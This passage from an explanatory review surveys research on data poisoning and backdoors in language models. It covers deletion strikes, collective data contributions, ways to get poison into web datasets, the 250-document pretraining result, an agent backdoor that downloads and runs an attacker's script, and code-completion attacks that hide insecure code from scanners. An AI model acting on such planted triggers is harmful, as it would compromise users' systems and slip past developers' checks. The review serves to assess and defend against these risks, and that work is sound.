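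*Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) shows why it helps strikers to coordinate. In a simplified version of its example, half the questions a model will face are about topic A and half are about topic B. Every question has a yes-or-no answer, and a model that has seen even one example from a topic answers every question on that topic correctly. Strikers can delete a fixed number of examples. Each topic independently has a 50% chance of being small enough for them to delete entirely, but they can never delete both.

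If the strikers succeed, the model guesses on half the questions and gets a quarter of all questions wrong. Strikers who pool their information can count the examples and attack the smaller topic. This succeeds three times in four, so the expected error rate is 3/16, or about 19%. Strikers who can't count the examples choose a topic blindly and succeed half the time, so the expected error rate is 1/8, or 12.5%.

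Cianfarani and Cohen also ran experiments on a small image classifier with 25,000 training images and an accuracy of about 88%. They deleted 9,000 of the images (36%) and retrained the classifier.

| Which images they deleted | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random images | 83.2% |
| The most valuable images, ranked once at the start | 81.6% |
| The most valuable images, ranked again after every 1,000 deletions | 62.7% |

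The researchers approximated each image's value, meaning the average accuracy it adds when combined with different subsets of the other images. Deleting images based on a single ranking did barely more damage than deleting them at random, but re-ranking them between rounds of deletions did far more. Real strikers would struggle to copy this because they would need to know the whole training set and see an updated model after each round, and no chatbot user has that access. When Cianfarani and Cohen estimated each image's value without looking at the rest of the training set, the deletions did less harm than random ones.

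### Coordinated contributions

A group can have more influence by contributing data than by withholding it. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) describes hypothetical freelancers who want a platform's classifier to associate their CVs with a certain skill. They add an unusual mark to their CVs and label them with that skill, so that the classifier learns to connect the mark with the skill.

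For a perfectly trained classifier, they prove that the group's success rate *S* is at least

*S* ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × Δ × ξ

Here α is the group's share of the data, and ξ is how often the mark appears in everyone's ordinary data. Δ measures how strongly the ordinary data favours a different label, and is at most 1. Suppose Δ is 1 and the mark appears in one ordinary CV in 10,000. A group that supplies 0.1% of the data is guaranteed at least 90% success. If the mark appears in one ordinary CV in 1,000, the group's guarantee falls to almost nothing. A small group can therefore succeed if it chooses a rare mark, just as a backdoor benefits from a rare trigger.

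The experiments matched the theory well. The researchers fine-tuned DistilBERT, a language model with about 66 million parameters, on 25,000 CVs to predict up to ten skills. A group that could change both the text and the labels needed less than 0.5% of the data, or fewer than 125 CVs, to control the prediction reliably. If members could change only the text, the group needed between 1% and 5% of the data, depending on the skill. Even then, it got the skill onto the classifier's list of predictions but couldn't reliably make it the top prediction. Training the model for longer made the group more successful.

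The result shows that 125 people acting together can achieve something that none of them could alone. A malicious contributor with 125 fake accounts could exploit the same effect. The result doesn't give a threshold for chatbots, which are much larger and do more than assign labels.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that changing one playlist had little effect on a music recommender, but a large enough group of users could steer it while leaving other users' recommendations mostly intact. Larger platforms may be easier targets, according to *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025), which studies groups that pool their data to work out the best strategy.

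Organising people is harder than it looks from the mathematics. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues note in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) that real movements tend to split into groups of different sizes and with different aims. People also have a reason to let others do the work. In a simple model by Hardt and colleagues, members give up an amount *c* to join and receive a benefit equal to the success rate *S*, while outsiders receive a fraction γ of that benefit. Joining is worthwhile only if *S* is greater than *c* / (1 − γ). If *c* is 0.1 and outsiders get half the benefit, *S* has to exceed 0.2. If outsiders get 90% of it, *S* would have to exceed 1, which is impossible for a success rate.

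### Deciding whether to allow training

The same free-rider problem applies to someone deciding whether to share honest data. GitHub promises that people who opt out of training can still use all of Copilot's features, so they benefit from any improvement without contributing to it. Users as a group have a reason to share if it leads to better tools, but that prospect gives most individual users almost no reason to do so.

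The case for sharing is stronger for people whose field has little other data, such as the users of a niche library. Their sessions may noticeably improve the help they and their colleagues get. They could also publish good documentation and worked examples, after checking them for secrets, and any developer's crawler could collect them. But published examples usually leave out the failed attempts and corrections that make sessions so informative.

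Secrets are the most common reason to refuse. Vincent gives the example of someone who opens a coding agent in a documents folder, forgetting that one of the notes contains a medical record. As with the leaked ChatGPT images, a stored record can leak even if it has barely changed the model. More organisations may also handle the data than the user expects. ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy* reports that GitHub may hire service providers to help with training, although they are allowed to use the data only for that work.

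Mistakes can be hard to undo. As of January 2026, Vincent could not find a major coding agent that let consumers delete individual transcripts from the company's servers. He is enthusiastic about these agents but recommends that almost everyone opt out. The exceptions are people who keep their files perfectly organised, manage the agent's permissions carefully and always run it in an isolated environment.

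Programmers who don't own the code they work on usually have no right to offer it for training, so an employer's ownership should decide the matter, however small the risk. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* forbids staff from using personal Copilot plans on the university's code unless they have turned training off and obtained written approval in advance. JetBrains lets people with company licences share detailed code data only if an administrator has enabled it.

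The worry about training one's own replacement is harder to assess. Vincent argues that sessions teach models how a person makes decisions and solves problems, which no filter can remove, and that the person gets only a subsidised subscription in return. But if one programmer's sessions barely improve a model, withholding them has little effect. Rare specialists and groups can have more effect by withholding theirs. Vincent suggests that programmers could pool the transcripts stored on their own computers, remove the sensitive parts and sell the collection to AI companies. Others may refuse to share their sessions simply because they don't want to take part, which is a good enough reason even if it doesn't affect the model.

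Someone who is still unsure should refuse for now, because they can allow training later but can't take their data back out of a finished model. JetBrains, for instance, may continue to train on a person's data for up to a year after they stop sharing it, and may keep using the resulting models after that. Allowing training makes the most sense for people who own their work, keep secrets out of their sessions and use tools that few others use.

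## Judging the risk from poisoned public text

An attacker who publishes poisoned text on the web still has to get it into a training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) describes two cheap and reliable ways to do this.

### How outsiders' text gets in

One way to poison a public dataset was to buy expired domains. Many datasets of captioned images contained web addresses instead of the images, so anyone training on them had to download the images. If a website's owner had let the domain lapse, an attacker could buy it and put different images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, for $60. They bought a few such domains, served no images from them, and logged more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned.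 They also looked for signs that someone had already tried this and found none.

The other attack targets Wikipedia's snapshots, the periodic copies that developers usually train on instead of the live site. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot permanently preserves whatever is on a page when it is copied. Carlini and colleagues could predict that time well enough to estimate that an attacker could get malicious edits into the snapshot for 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Among the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. They made no edits, and Wikipedia's blocks and rate limits would probably keep a real attacker well below these numbers.

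Hash checks now partly fix the domain problem. The maintainers of six datasets publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a fingerprint that changes if the file does, and Carlini and colleagues added a hash check to the most popular download tool. But websites often resize or re-encode images for innocent reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million matched the originals, so strict checking would discard most of the surviving images. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

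For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in a random order, or holding each snapshot for a day so that it could include moderators' corrections. They estimated that the delay would cut the surviving vandalism to about a fifth. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues reported no change to the snapshots. They also had no ready fix for general web crawls such as Common Crawl, because nobody holds a trusted original to compare each page with.

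An attacker who uses comment sections doesn't have to buy or time anything. Graf and colleagues simulated this kind of attack and got an inclusion rate of 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to target about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into a corpus, and they give a range of 100,000 to 1 million. But only 3.4% of crawled pages have comments, and an attacker could ignore the rest, so the number of comments posted could be nearer 6,500 if every site accepted them. Automated posting could easily produce that many.

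Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims about brands.

### Poisoning 0.1% of a corpus

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested what poison does once it is in the training data. They trained models of 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. Poison made up 0.1% of each model's tokens, or 100 million. They then gave every model clean fine-tuning and preference tuning. They tried four attacks.

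- *Gibberish.* A trigger makes the model produce random characters. After post-training, the poisoned models did so in up to 100% of individual responses. Without the trigger, their responses were indistinguishable from those of unpoisoned models. A publisher might even want this backdoor, since putting the trigger on its pages would stop a model from using them.
- *Leaking the prompt.* A trigger makes the model repeat the text it has received, which may include a company's private instructions. Taking the best of ten attempts per prompt, the larger poisoned models leaked more than unpoisoned models did under a hand-written extraction prompt. The 604-million-parameter model leaked less.
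- *Biased comparisons.* The model favours one product over another, or gets a factual comparison wrong, with no trigger needed. The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to two opposing answers, and found a consistent shift toward the planted one.
- *Breaking safety rules.* A trigger is supposed to make the model comply with harmful requests. This attack failed at every size.

That failure occurred because the models had never learned the behaviour, not because of safety training. This behaviour requires a coherent answer to a harmful request, and the models often produced nonsense when the trigger appeared. A more capable model might learn the behaviour from the same data.

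Zhang and colleagues also tested lower poison shares for the gibberish attack. A share of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and even 0.001%, or 1 million tokens, had a clear effect that survived post-training. They didn't try lower shares for the other attacks. They also trained their models on only about 5% of the data used in a full training run for the model family they copied.

Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could realistically poison 0.1% of a model's pretraining data. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the corpus they sampled from, so poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would affect a little under 0.3% of the whole. Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up only 0.04% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, so the same attack would reach at most 0.0026% of it. But the mix is so large that 0.0026% is about 150 million tokens, more poison than they used. Whether the attack has become harder depends on whether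 a model responds to the share of poison or to the amount. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test this because they trained every model on the same number of tokens.

### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of compute, so the larger models got far more clean text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random positions. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text. With three runs of each combination, they trained 72 models.

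The planted behaviour was again gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues measured it using perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average training penalty per token. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if the probability is 0.01, the perplexity is 100. Random tokens therefore have much higher perplexity than ordinary prose. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

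With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The researchers tried no numbers in between, so the attack may need fewer than 250 documents in this setting.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest model trained on 260 billion:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter model. That is about 22 times their share of the other model's data, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both models.

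Much of this is probably because the trigger is rare, so extra clean text almost never contradicts the planted association. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution that occurs.

Souly and colleagues also tested Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, by resuming its pretraining from saved copies. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned items the model had trained on. It made little difference whether they added the poison early, halfway through or near the end of pretraining.

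Training programs process data in batches, with one parameter update per batch, and the model needed more poisoned items when they filled more of each batch. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. When they used batches of pure poison, the backdoor worked well after four batches, or about 4,100 items. An attacker may therefore need more than 250 items, even for a fairly simple behaviour.

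### How the backdoor fades

The German backdoor weakened slowly when Pythia continued training on clean text. In one test, its success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so each further drop took much longer than the last. The speed also depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, in a way they couldn't explain. Clean training also made the model less likely to react to strings that merely resembled the trigger, so a tester would be less likely to find the surviving backdoor by chance.

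Fine-tuning worked much better. When the researchers trained Pythia on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. This supports the argument by He and colleagues that later training can overwrite poison. But the examples directly targeted the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor may have no post-training data that counters it. Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 gibberish models through post-training, so the 250-document result describes pretrained models, not finished assistants.

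### Poison in fine-tuning data

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success rate.

They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model of undisclosed size, which they fine-tuned through the company's public service. The language-switching backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed in more than 80% of individual responses, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

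Training settings had a bigger effect than the quantity of clean data. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters, and raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. The order of the examples also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean examples afterwards almost completely removed the backdoor.

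*SilentCall* (2026) also found that success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but the number needed was much higher. It reports 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, that tried to make an AI agent perform a hidden tool call. A run counted as successful if the attack worked at least 90% of the time. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, which made up 49% of the smallest dataset, and success became common only from about 1,000. Near that threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed. This was a narrower test than Souly and colleagues' because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, rather than a hundredfold.

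The clean data in those runs still taught the model to behave normally when the trigger was absent. An attacker who added more poison than there was clean data risked producing a model that misbehaved all the time, which a developer would soon notice.

### When the share matters

Poison that simply makes a model worse follows a different rule. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies how corrupted pretraining text raises a model's perplexity on clean text. It approximates the relative increase as

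Δ(ε) ≈ *C* × ε^*a*

where ε is the share of tokens that are poisoned. The values of *C* and *a* change with the size of the model and how long it has trained. Here, more clean data does help. It lowers ε, and it gives the model more practice at exactly what the researchers are measuring. Someone who wanted to degrade a model in general would therefore have to produce more poison as the corpus grew.

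Planted opinions are harder to classify. They have no trigger, but ordinary text may seldom discuss the comparison an attacker cares about. Graf and colleagues trained models on 40 tokens per parameter with different shares of poisoned text favouring one brand over another, and their results allow a rough check.

| Model size | Poison share | Poison tokens | Shift toward the planted brand after pretraining |
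|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

Similar amounts of poison had similar effects, even though the poison's share of the training data differed tenfold. Other pairs of models in the study match less closely, and Graf and colleagues did not design it to answer this question. Still, this comparison suggests that a larger corpus offers little protection on subjects the rest of the corpus rarely covers.

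### A backdoor that runs commands

Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor far more dangerous than one that produces gibberish. It made an AI agent run a command that would download a script from the attacker's website and execute it. The attacker could change the script at any time, and so could do almost anything the agent had permission to do on the user's computer.

The team trained models of 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then used fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands.

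They tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. Such a path looks ordinary, and an employee of the company could easily include one in a request without the attacker's help.

The table shows the attack success rate after all post-training, averaged over three training runs.

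| Model size | Ordinary-looking trigger, 32 attempts per prompt | Ordinary-looking trigger, 1 attempt | Rare trigger, 32 attempts per prompt | Rare trigger, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues emphasize the 32-attempt figures because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. The single-attempt figures are a better guide to what happens when one user makes one request. Even these are high for the ordinary-looking trigger, which worked about half the time at 4 billion parameters.

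The rare trigger worked fairly often on a few prompts and almost never on most. If every attempt had an independent 1.8% chance of success, about 44% of prompts would produce the command at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did.

The test prompts may explain part of the gap between the triggers. Prompts with the ordinary-looking trigger were requests to set something up, which could plausibly involve downloading and running a script. Prompts with the rare trigger were for unrelated jobs, such as checking files or logs, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloading or installing. The ordinary-looking trigger may also be more effective in itself, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the prompts.

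The poison did cause the behaviour, though, because models trained without it never produced the command. After post-training, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of responses to prompts without the trigger. They also did about as well as clean models on tests of general ability.

### Why a rule in prose outlasted examples

Hu and colleagues wrote their poison in two forms. One imitated conversations in which a message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. The other stated the rule in ordinary documents, such as changelogs and forum answers, without showing an assistant following it.

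The prose worked much better than the imitation conversations. At 4 billion parameters and 32 attempts per prompt, the prose reached the 92.7% shown in the table with the ordinary-looking trigger, while the imitation conversations reached 3.2%. With the rare trigger, the prose reached 10.5% and the imitation conversations 0.0%.

The researchers think the two forms teach different things. A conversation teaches the model how to respond to a certain kind of message. Clean post-training can easily replace that planted habit because it supplies more than 140,000 examples of how to respond to messages. A prose document teaches something closer to a fact about what a situation requires. Post-training shows the agent how to issue commands but doesn't correct the false fact, so the agent can still act on it.

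This would also explain why the backdoor became stronger during clean fine-tuning. With the ordinary-looking trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate over 32 attempts rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after fine-tuning. The pretrained model hadn't yet learned the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands. Later preference tuning and reinforcement learning barely changed the rate. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could badly underestimate the danger.

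The explanation is still a hypothesis. The prose documents also came in 50 styles and the conversations in only 20, and greater variety may have helped the rule carry over to new situations.

### Comparing the studies in tokens

Counting documents can mislead because their lengths vary. Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents, averaging about 200 tokens each, at all three model sizes, and the command never appeared after post-training. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because those documents total about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of what Souly and colleagues used.

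| Experiment | Model size | Poison tokens | Poison share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: gibberish | Up to 7 billion | 1 million | 0.001% | Clear effect after post-training |
| Souly and colleagues: gibberish | 13 billion | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Successful after pretraining |
| Hu and colleagues: command, ordinary-looking trigger | 4 billion | 100 million | 0.1% | 92.7% in 32 attempts, 50.9% in one |
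| Hu and colleagues: command, rare trigger | 4 billion | 100 million | 0.1% | 10.5% in 32 attempts, 1.8% in one |
| Hu and colleagues: command, rare trigger | 4 billion | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% in 32 attempts, 0.07% in one |
| Hu and colleagues: command, ordinary-looking trigger | 4 billion | 50,000 | 0.00005% | 0% in 32 attempts |

The fairest comparison is between the two experiments that used about half a million poison tokens. In Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model, the trigger reliably produced gibberish. In Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter agent, the command appeared about once in 1,400 responses. Post-training explains some of the difference, since only Hu and colleagues' model had been through it. It probably doesn't explain all of the difference, because Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack survived post-training with only twice as much poison.

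The 1.4% figure is uncertain because it comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison scored only 0.8%. The ordinary-looking trigger might have worked better with 500,000 tokens, but Hu and colleagues didn't test that combination at 4 billion parameters.

### Does a fixed number suffice?

There is good evidence that a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough to teach a model a simple behaviour with a rare trigger. The evidence covers pretraining and fine-tuning, several model families and a wide range of dataset sizes. Anthropic, whose researchers worked on the 250-document study, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. Similarly, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says the result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex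 policy for stealing data.

The claim that the number of poisoned items needed stays about the same as the clean data grows is easy to confuse with the claim that this number is small. *SilentCall* supports the first claim for a more complicated behaviour, but its threshold of 750 or more fine-tuning examples is many times what Souly and colleagues needed to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch languages. A harder behaviour may need more poisoned items, even if that number stays roughly constant as the clean data grows.

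Hu and colleagues' experiments can't yet confirm even that much for pretraining. They put 50,000 documents with the rare trigger into each of three corpora of different sizes. After post-training, the attack success rate with 32 attempts per prompt was 0.6% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 20.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model. Neither the number of these documents nor their share of the corpus predicts that pattern. Each figure comes from one run, so chance may explain most of the pattern.

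Applying these results to frontier models is a bigger extrapolation. The Olmo 3 pretraining mix has 5.93 trillion tokens, about 23 times as many as Souly and colleagues' largest corpus. For a 7-billion-parameter model, that is about 850 tokens per parameter, while Souly and colleagues never went above 40. If 250 poisoned documents were spread evenly through that mix, they would be about 24 billion tokens apart. A backdoor that fades under clean training might fade between one poisoned document and the next. The number of poisoned documents needed hardly changed as the gaps grew to about a billion tokens, which is a reason to expect the pattern to continue for a while, but none of these studies tested gaps of 24 billion.

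The effect of model size is unsettled too. Hu and colleagues' backdoor worked better on larger models, and they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. But in Graf and colleagues' tests, larger models kept less of a planted shift in brand preferences after fine-tuning. The 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of it, while the 709-million and 1.3-billion-parameter models kept less than 15%. The results may differ because only the backdoor used a trigger. All of these models are far smaller than the ones people now use.

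A developer should therefore assume that a few hundred documents could plant a simple backdoor in a large pretrained model, even though the experiments stop at 13 billion parameters. Such documents are fairly easy to catch, because long runs of random tokens look nothing like normal writing. Prose stating a false rule is much harder to filter, and it produced the most dangerous result in these studies. But that result took about 500,000 documents, and an attacker would have to get all of them past the crawler and the filters.

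## Judging the risk from contributed code

Code can work as intended and still be unsafe. Suppose a programmer asks an assistant for a function that looks up a customer by name, and it writes one that pastes the name straight into a database command. The function works for ordinary names and passes its tests. But someone who types part of a command instead of a name may be able to read or delete the whole database. Programmers call this flaw SQL injection.

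An attacker who wants a model to suggest such flaws needs the suggestions to run, because programmers discard code that doesn't, but code that runs can still hide many flaws. The model also learns from text that a computer never executes, such as comments, variable names and line breaks, so an attacker can use this text to carry poison or serve as a trigger. A flaw that the model learns can end up in many programs, and the people writing them may not look closely. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites evidence that developers skip reviews and rate AI-written code as safer than human-written code even when it isn't.

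### Hiding the insecure code

Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, were the first to poison code completion. They attacked a completer based on GPT-2, with over 100 million parameters, and an older system called Pythia (unrelated to the open model of that name in the previous section). The training corpus was 2,800 popular GitHub repositories. Most of the attacks added 800 to 2,400 poisoned files. These files used an outdated, insecure option wherever a programmer had to choose an encryption setting. They had to follow Python's grammar but didn't have to work, because developers have no practical way to test every file in a training set.

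The attack could also target a single victim by training the model to suggest the insecure option only in files with a distinctive feature, such as a company's copyright line. Getting files into the training corpus also looked easy. Developers often choose repositories by their GitHub stars, about 600 stars put a project among the top 5,000 in Python, and several websites sell stars. But the paper's most dramatic results, including one in which the insecure option went from never to always being the top suggestion, come from model poisoning, so they don't show what someone could achieve by contributing files.

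Schuster and colleagues left the insecure code where a static analyser, a program that checks code for dangerous patterns without running it, could find it. In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) moved the insecure code into docstrings, the comments that describe what a function does. Static analysers usually ignore docstrings, but the model still learned the flaw and wrote it as working code. Another version of the attack also left out the most suspicious word and taught the model to supply it from the surrounding code, so a developer who searched the training data for the dangerous phrase would find nothing.

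The table shows how often an attack succeeded at least once in 10 or 50 attempts on a 350-million-parameter model when poison made up 0.2% of the fine-tuning data.

| Where the insecure code was | 10 attempts per prompt | 50 attempts per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| In ordinary code | 41.9% | 56.9% |
| In docstrings | 41.3% | 54.6% |
| In docstrings, with the telltale word missing | 20.4% | 38.5% |

Hiding the poison in docstrings barely reduced the attack's success rate over ten attempts, but leaving out the word halved it. A programmer who accepts the first suggestion would encounter the flaw at a lower rate than any of these figures.

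In all these attacks, the poisoned model wrote the flaw openly, so a programmer could catch it by scanning the finished code. In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to rewrite insecure code so that it kept its function and its flaw but no longer matched the scanners' rules. The model learned the disguised version, so its suggestions also passed. The disguised code got past five static analysers, as well as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 acting as reviewers. Both models are now old, and a current one might do better.

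### Formatting as a trigger

A trigger is useless if it never appears in the victim's code. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) therefore used formatting that many programmers apply automatically. Tools called formatters rearrange spaces, indentation and line breaks to follow a house style without changing what the program does. The researchers examined the 100 most popular Python repositories on GitHub and, after excluding unsuitable ones, found that 68% required contributors to follow a code style. Their main trigger was the style of Yapf, the most distinctive of the five formatters they tried.

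Their attacker has far more power than a contributor. The attacker downloads an open model, fine-tunes it, and publishes it on a site such as Hugging Face as a secure coding assistant. A programmer who already uses Yapf and installs the model then activates the backdoor by working as usual. In Fendley and colleagues' terms, this is model poisoning.

The researchers fine-tuned the model in two stages, first using real scripts to teach it to recognise five code styles. They then trained it on matched examples, in which code in the trigger style continued with a flawed function and other code continued with a safe one. They ran this second stage separately for each of five types of flaw.

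The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, wrote vulnerable code when completing real scripts relevant to each flaw. The model had one attempt per prompt.

| Type of flaw | Poisoned model, trigger style | Poisoned model, no trigger | Original model, trigger style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to check input | 90.9% | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| Giving access to the wrong files | 64.8% | 5.4% | 3.5% |
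| Running an outsider's system commands | 80.9% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Putting an outsider's script in a web page | 95.2% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| SQL injection | 35.3% | 1.1% | 4.2% |

The rates were lower on randomly chosen scripts. With the trigger, the model failed to check input in 46.8% of them and wrote SQL injection flaws in only 1.0%, presumably because many of the scripts didn't call for code that could have these flaws.

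The attack also worked on models with 7 billion, 14 billion and 70 billion parameters. Telling the 32-billion-parameter model to write secure code made almost no difference. Further fine-tuning on about 8,000 secure scripts didn't help much either. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the attack's success rate went from 97.6% to 97.8% for unchecked input and fell from 72.4% to 60.2% for SQL injection.

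The poisoned models showed some signs of the attack. The 32-billion-parameter model's score on HumanEval, a standard coding test, fell from 85.4% to 80.0% after poisoning with the input flaw and to 73.8% after poisoning with SQL injection. The researchers counted vulnerable completions with a scanner called CodeQL, so a programmer who ran the same checks would have caught every flaw in the table. But another scanner, Meta's CodeShield, missed all the vulnerable code for three of the four flaws on which they tested it.

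### How much data the style attack needed

To get the 90.9% result, the attacker first trained the model on 100,258 scripts that taught it the styles, then on 19,846 examples, about half of them poisoned. The attacker supplied all of this data and decided its order, so the result is evidence of the risk in downloading models from strangers. It is much weaker evidence of the risk from contributors, whose position is closer to that of the attacker in Hu and colleagues' study of agents.

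Two of Tran and colleagues' side experiments suggest that a contributor would struggle to copy the attack. In one, they combined the poisoned and ordinary examples in a single training run for the 7-billion-parameter model. Poison made up roughly 8% of the mix, yet the model wrote no more vulnerable code than before. The researchers attribute this to the imbalance between poisoned and ordinary examples. Another likely reason is that about 20,000 of the ordinary scripts were in the trigger style, or two for every poisoned example. Unlike a rare trigger, a popular code style is common in clean data, where it usually appears with harmless code. However, the rates of vulnerable code after training were nearly identical to the original model's, which is odd after any fine-tuning, so this result is only weak evidence that the attack is hard to copy.

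The other experiment used real flawed code instead of generated code. The researchers scanned 6 million scripts from The Stack, a public collection of code, and fine-tuned a model on the vulnerable ones. Its rate of unchecked input rose from 3.4% to 38.2%, but its rate of putting outsiders' scripts in web pages rose only from 0.5% to 2.3%. The researchers found too few examples of the system-command flaw to train on. A model can therefore learn some flaws from public code without anyone planting them, at least when it is fine-tuned only on the vulnerable scripts.

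### Flaws that nobody planted

Ordinary training data contains plenty of bad code. Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, ran a scanner over 113,811 Python functions from GitHub. It flagged about 6% for problems such as passwords written into the code, though some of these were false alarms.

Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, tested whether models pick up such problems. They scanned 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack and found quality issues in 4.98%. Most of the scanner's rules concern security, but some cover matters such as performance. They fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on all the functions, had it write 551,000 new ones, and found issues in 5.85% of those. They then removed the flagged functions, along with some that had syntax errors, and fine-tuned the original model on the rest. The share of generated functions with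 issues fell to 2.16%, and the code was about as likely to be correct as before.

This is good evidence that a model learns bad coding patterns from a small share of its data. But the researchers used the same scanner to clean the data and to judge the results, so the improvement may not extend to flaws that the scanner can't detect. Xia and Alalfi also compared models trained with and without the flagged code, but their comparison adds little because they used only five prompts and most of the answers were wrong.

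Measured rates of insecure code from finished models vary widely. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave seven models 500 prompts each and found vulnerabilities in 55.8% of the outputs on average, ranging from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o, neither of which is a current model. The worst results came from tasks involving integer arithmetic and memory allocation, where mistakes are easy to make. *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites a survey of 7,703 GitHub files credited to AI tools, which found a known type of weakness in 12.1% of the Python files. The survey is probably a better guide to everyday code, though it misses AI-written files that nobody labelled.

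Even clean data can produce something like a backdoor. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that "natural backdoors" were common in six code models, most of them small or old. If most functions containing a certain variable name happen to be safe, a bug-finding model may learn to treat the name as a sign of safety. The researchers found these accidental triggers weaker than planted ones but harder to tell apart from normal code.

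Flaws can also spread without training. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) warns that an agent may use vulnerable code in a project as a template for new code. If the programmer accepts the new code and allows training on the session, a later model may learn from it too.

### When insecure code affects other behaviour

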